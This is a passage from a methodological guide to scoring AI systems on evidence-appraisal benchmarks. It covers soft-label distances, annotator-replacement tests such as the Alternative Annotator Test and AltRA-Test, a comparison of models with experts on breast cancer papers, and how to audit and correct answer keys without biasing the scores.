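A simple measure of the distance between a system's answer and the experts' soft label is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. Suppose 60% of the experts answer "high" and 40% choose the adjacent rating on a three-level scale. A system that answers "high" puts 100% on it, so its distance is (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4 and its score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. For ordered ratings, the distance can also count how many steps the weight has to move. Matching the experts' distribution means moving 40% of the weight by one step, a distance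 of 0.4. The greatest possible distance is two steps, so the score is 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.8.

| System's answer | Single answer | Any defensible answer | Soft label, unordered | Soft label, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Some concerns | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 50% high, 40% some concerns, 10% low | 1 (its top answer) | 1 (its top answer) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

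The ordered distance gives some credit for "low", which no expert chose. A builder who considers that answer simply wrong should use the unordered distance.

The choice of method can change which system looks better. A benchmark might have 80 agreed items and 20 contested ones, with experts split 60% to 40% on each contested item, as in the example. System A gets 76 agreed items right. On the contested items, it gives the majority answer 8 times and the minority answer 12 times. System B gets 70 agreed items right. On the contested items, it gives the majority answer 14 times and an answer no expert chose 6 times.

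| Method | System A | System B | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 84 | 84 | 100 |
| Any defensible answer | 96 | 84 | 100 |
| Soft label, unordered | 85.6 | 78.4 | 92 |
| Agreed items only | 76 (95%) | 70 (88%) | 80 |
| Contested items only, any defensible answer | 20 (100%) | 14 (70%) | 20 |

The systems tie when scored against single answers, even though on six contested items B gave an answer that no expert would defend. The highest possible soft-label score is 92, because a system that gives one answer per item can earn at most 0.6 on each contested item.

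Accepting any defensible answer is easy to explain but makes guesses more likely to score. If two of three ratings are acceptable, a random guess earns the point two thirds of the time. This method also requires checking the experts' reasons, because otherwise one expert's mistake would count as an acceptable answer.

Soft labels reward a system for predicting what the experts would say. This makes sense if the disagreement is a matter of judgement, but not if the minority is right. If the two experts who chose "some concerns" had noticed a decisive footnote that the other three missed, a system that also noticed it and chose "some concerns" with certainty would score only 0.4. Soft labels also need more experts per trial than most appraisal projects can afford, as explained in the section on unresolved items.

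For evidence appraisal, separate scores for agreed and contested items are the most useful. Exact matching works for items on which experts agree, and accepting any checked answer works for those on which they disagree. A builder who wants a single total can report it beside the separate scores.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Another approach does without a key and asks whether an AI could take the place of one of the annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure for this that requires at least three human annotators:

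1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining annotators the AI matches, and what share the left-out annotator matches.
3. Find the percentage of items on which the AI does at least as well as the left-out annotator, and the percentage on which the annotator does at least as well as the AI. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the AI's percentage is significantly higher than the annotator's percentage minus an allowance. The recommended allowance is 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for skilled annotators and 10 for crowdworkers, because experts cost more to employ.
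5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The AI passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

For example, suppose two annotators answer "yes", a third answers "no", and the AI answers "yes". When the third annotator is left out, the AI matches both of the others and the third annotator matches neither, so the AI does better. When one of the "yes" annotators is left out, the AI and that annotator each match one of the remaining two, so they tie.

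The size of the allowance can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 items the AI does better than a given annotator on 15, worse on 20, and equally well on 65. The AI then does at least as well as the annotator on 80% of items, and the annotator does at least as well as the AI on 85%. The AI succeeds against this annotator with the 20-point allowance used for experts (p = 0.007), but not with the 10-point allowance used for crowdworkers (p = 0.20). An AI can therefore pass while matching the panel slightly less often than the people it would replace. That may be acceptable to someone who wants cheap labels, but it doesn't show that the AI appraises as well as an expert.

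Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items. They tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of these at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Results also varied within datasets. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models that could read images passed on questions about colour but had trouble with questions about shape. Developers of appraisal benchmarks should likewise run the test separately for each question, since a model might match experts on how investigators generated the random sequence but not on missing data.

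The original test requires the same annotators to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, swaps one of the three for the AI's label, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the swap. The AI passes if there is good statistical evidence that the swap increases disagreement by no more than 10%. For example, if alpha among the humans is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60, so alpha may fall by at most 0.06, to 0.34.

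Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, none of which concerns evidence appraisal. With the best prompt for each dataset, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 9 and 8 of the 17 they could process. No model passed on a dataset about loneliness, where humans agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.90 that fell to 0.57 after the swap with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which would probably pass on more datasets.

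Few existing appraisal datasets could use either test. Both need at least three independent human labels per item, and a consensus label doesn't count as a third because it comes from the other two. *ROBoto2*, for instance, checks agreement on 20 reports with two annotators each. Omar and colleagues also recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because in simulations a model answering at random began to pass when alpha fell below 0.1. Agreement among Minozzi's four uncalibrated RoB 2 raters was 0.16, which would be too low.

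### Three experts and an AI on 24 papers

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) applies a similar idea to scientific papers. The researchers chose 24 papers relevant to whether a virus related to one that causes mammary tumours in mice causes breast cancer in humans. Three experts from a pool of seven assessed each paper without seeing any AI answers. They judged its reliability, the strength of its evidence and whether it met criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. The researchers then added one model's answers to the experts' and measured whether agreement changed.

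For multiple-choice questions, agreement was the share of pairs of answers that matched. A simple yes-or-no example shows how an added answer affects it:

| Experts' answers | AI's answer | Matching pairs, experts only | Matching pairs with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | Yes | 3 of 3 | 6 of 6 |
| Yes, yes, yes | No | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 |
| Yes, yes, no | Yes | 1 of 3 | 3 of 6 |
| Yes, yes, no | No | 1 of 3 | 2 of 6 |

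In the last row, the AI sides with the lone dissenter and the share stays at one third. A model that did this on every split question would not lower agreement on any of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to side with the dissenter on multiple-choice questions, and adding them left agreement about the same. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Nano sided more often with the majority, and adding them raised agreement.

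Across all question types, adding GPT-5 or GPT-5 Nano made no significant difference to agreement, while adding either Gemini model lowered it. The Gemini models were much more likely to rate a paper as meeting the criteria for cancer causation. One paper only correlated changes in mouse populations with breast cancer rates, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 8 out of 10 on these criteria and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it 10.

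The researchers found no significant difference across 24 papers and conclude that the two OpenAI models were indistinguishable from experts, but a study this small can easily miss a real drop in agreement. AltRA-Test is stricter because a model passes only if the data show that any drop is small.

The experts' agreement may also have been weaker than it looks. At least two of the three gave the same answer to 92% of the multiple-choice questions, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.34. At least two of three people will always match on a question with two possible answers, and if they guess at random, they will match 62.5% of the time on a question with four. The researchers considered alpha misleading and designed their own measures instead, none of which corrects for chance.

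### Recognising a system better than the experts

Tests based on agreement can detect that an AI is more accurate than the experts if the experts' errors are independent. Suppose three annotators each answer 85% of yes-or-no questions correctly and an AI answers all of them correctly. In the Alternative Annotator Test, the AI would do at least as well as a left-out annotator on 99.7% of items, and the annotator would do at least as well as the AI on 89.2%. In AltRA-Test, replacing one annotator with the AI would raise alpha from 0.49 to about 0.63 if the correct answers are split evenly between yes and no. A rise in agreement after the replacement can therefore mean that the AI is more accurate than a typical annotator.

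One of the image datasets used by Omar and colleagues provides some evidence for this. It has correct answers that are separate from the human annotators' labels, and the annotators were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the annotators passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Calderon and colleagues prove that a system that copies the annotators' majority vote gets the highest possible score on their test, 100%. In the example with three annotators, this system outscores a perfect AI, even though the majority vote is wrong on 6% of questions.

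Errors that experts share are a bigger problem. If all three experts overlook a footnote about unblinded staff, an AI that finds it disagrees with all of them and scores below an AI that matches them by overlooking it too. Agreement data can't show which AI is right, so someone has to check the trial report.

One evaluator searched the breast cancer papers for internal contradictions and, after discussion with the team, listed 13. GPT-5 found only one of the 13 when given the full papers. It also reported five that the evaluator had missed and two that it had fabricated or misread.

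| GPT-5's result | Evaluator's original list | List with GPT-5's five valid finds added |
|---|---|---|
| Share of listed contradictions found | 1 of 13 (8%) | 6 of 18 (33%) |
| Share of reported contradictions that are on the list | 1 of 8 (13%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |

Most of the contradictions GPT-5 reported were real, although the original list makes it look as if it invented most of them. It missed 12 that a person had found. When the researchers gave it only the relevant passages, it found 12 of the 13, so it apparently had more trouble locating contradictions in a long paper than understanding them.

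### Re-examining the labels

Benchmark builders can look for errors in a finished answer key by checking the items where an AI's answer differs from the gold label. RoBuster likely has such an error for the trial of activity monitors mentioned earlier, where the guide's 95% threshold seems to support GPT-3.5's answer over the expert's.

Reviewers comparing the AI's answer with the expert's should not know which is which, because some will trust the AI too much and others too little. The coordinator can show only the two answers and the passages cited for them, in random order. Showing the reasons too could reveal the source even with names removed, if the AI's are long and polished and the expert's are two words in a form. Reviewers should not have made the original label, and they need the full report and the annotation guide. They should also be able to decide that both answers are defensible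 or that neither is right.

Checking the answer key only where an AI disagrees with it biases the results in that AI's favor. At least on yes-or-no questions, every correction turns a mismatch into a match, so corrections can only raise the AI's score. Errors the AI shares with the key stay hidden because nobody checks the answers where they agree.

For example, two systems could each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly when the key has 60 wrong labels. System A repeats 30 of the key's errors, while system B's errors are independent of the key's. Reviewers check all 100 questions where A differs from the key and correct the 30 wrong labels they find.

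| Key | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0% | 85.2% |
| After checking only A's disagreements | 93.0% | 87.6% |
| After correcting all 60 errors | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The partial correction improves the answer key but widens the score gap between two equally good systems from 4.8 points to 5.4. Readers would also think system A was more accurate than it is.

When checking a gold label, comparing it with other models' answers helps only somewhat. In the study of breast cancer papers, the models' answers agreed with one another more than the experts' did, so several models may well share an error. If all the models' answers differ from the gold label, that is a good reason to recheck the label but not enough reason to change it.

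The builder should mix the disputed items with a random sample of items where the AI and the key agree. Reviewers can answer every item from the report before seeing any earlier answer, so that they can't tell which items are disputed. In the example, A agrees with the original key on 900 items, and 30 of those shared answers are wrong. A random sample of 200 of these items would contain about seven errors, which gives an error rate of 3.5% with a 95% interval from about 1.4% to 7%.

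The builder can then estimate A's true accuracy without finding every error. About 96.5% of the 900 agreed answers are right, or 868, and A was right on another 30 in the check of disagreements, for a total of 898 out of 1,000, close to the true 900. If the sample contains many errors, or errors that all come from one rule, the builder should recheck every item that the rule affects.

Benchmark maintainers should publish corrections in a new version of the answer key and keep the old version available. For each changed label, they should give the old and new answers, the passage and rule that justify the change, and how the error was found. For the activity-monitor trial, the entry might read: "We changed the label for nearly complete data from no to yes because the trial had data for 99 of 104 participants (95.2%), which is above the guide's threshold. We found the error through a disagreement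 with GPT-3.5."

The builder also has to recalculate any domain and overall ratings that a correction affects, then rescore every system on the leaderboard from its stored answers. The same answers might score 88% on version 1.0 and 90% on version 1.1.
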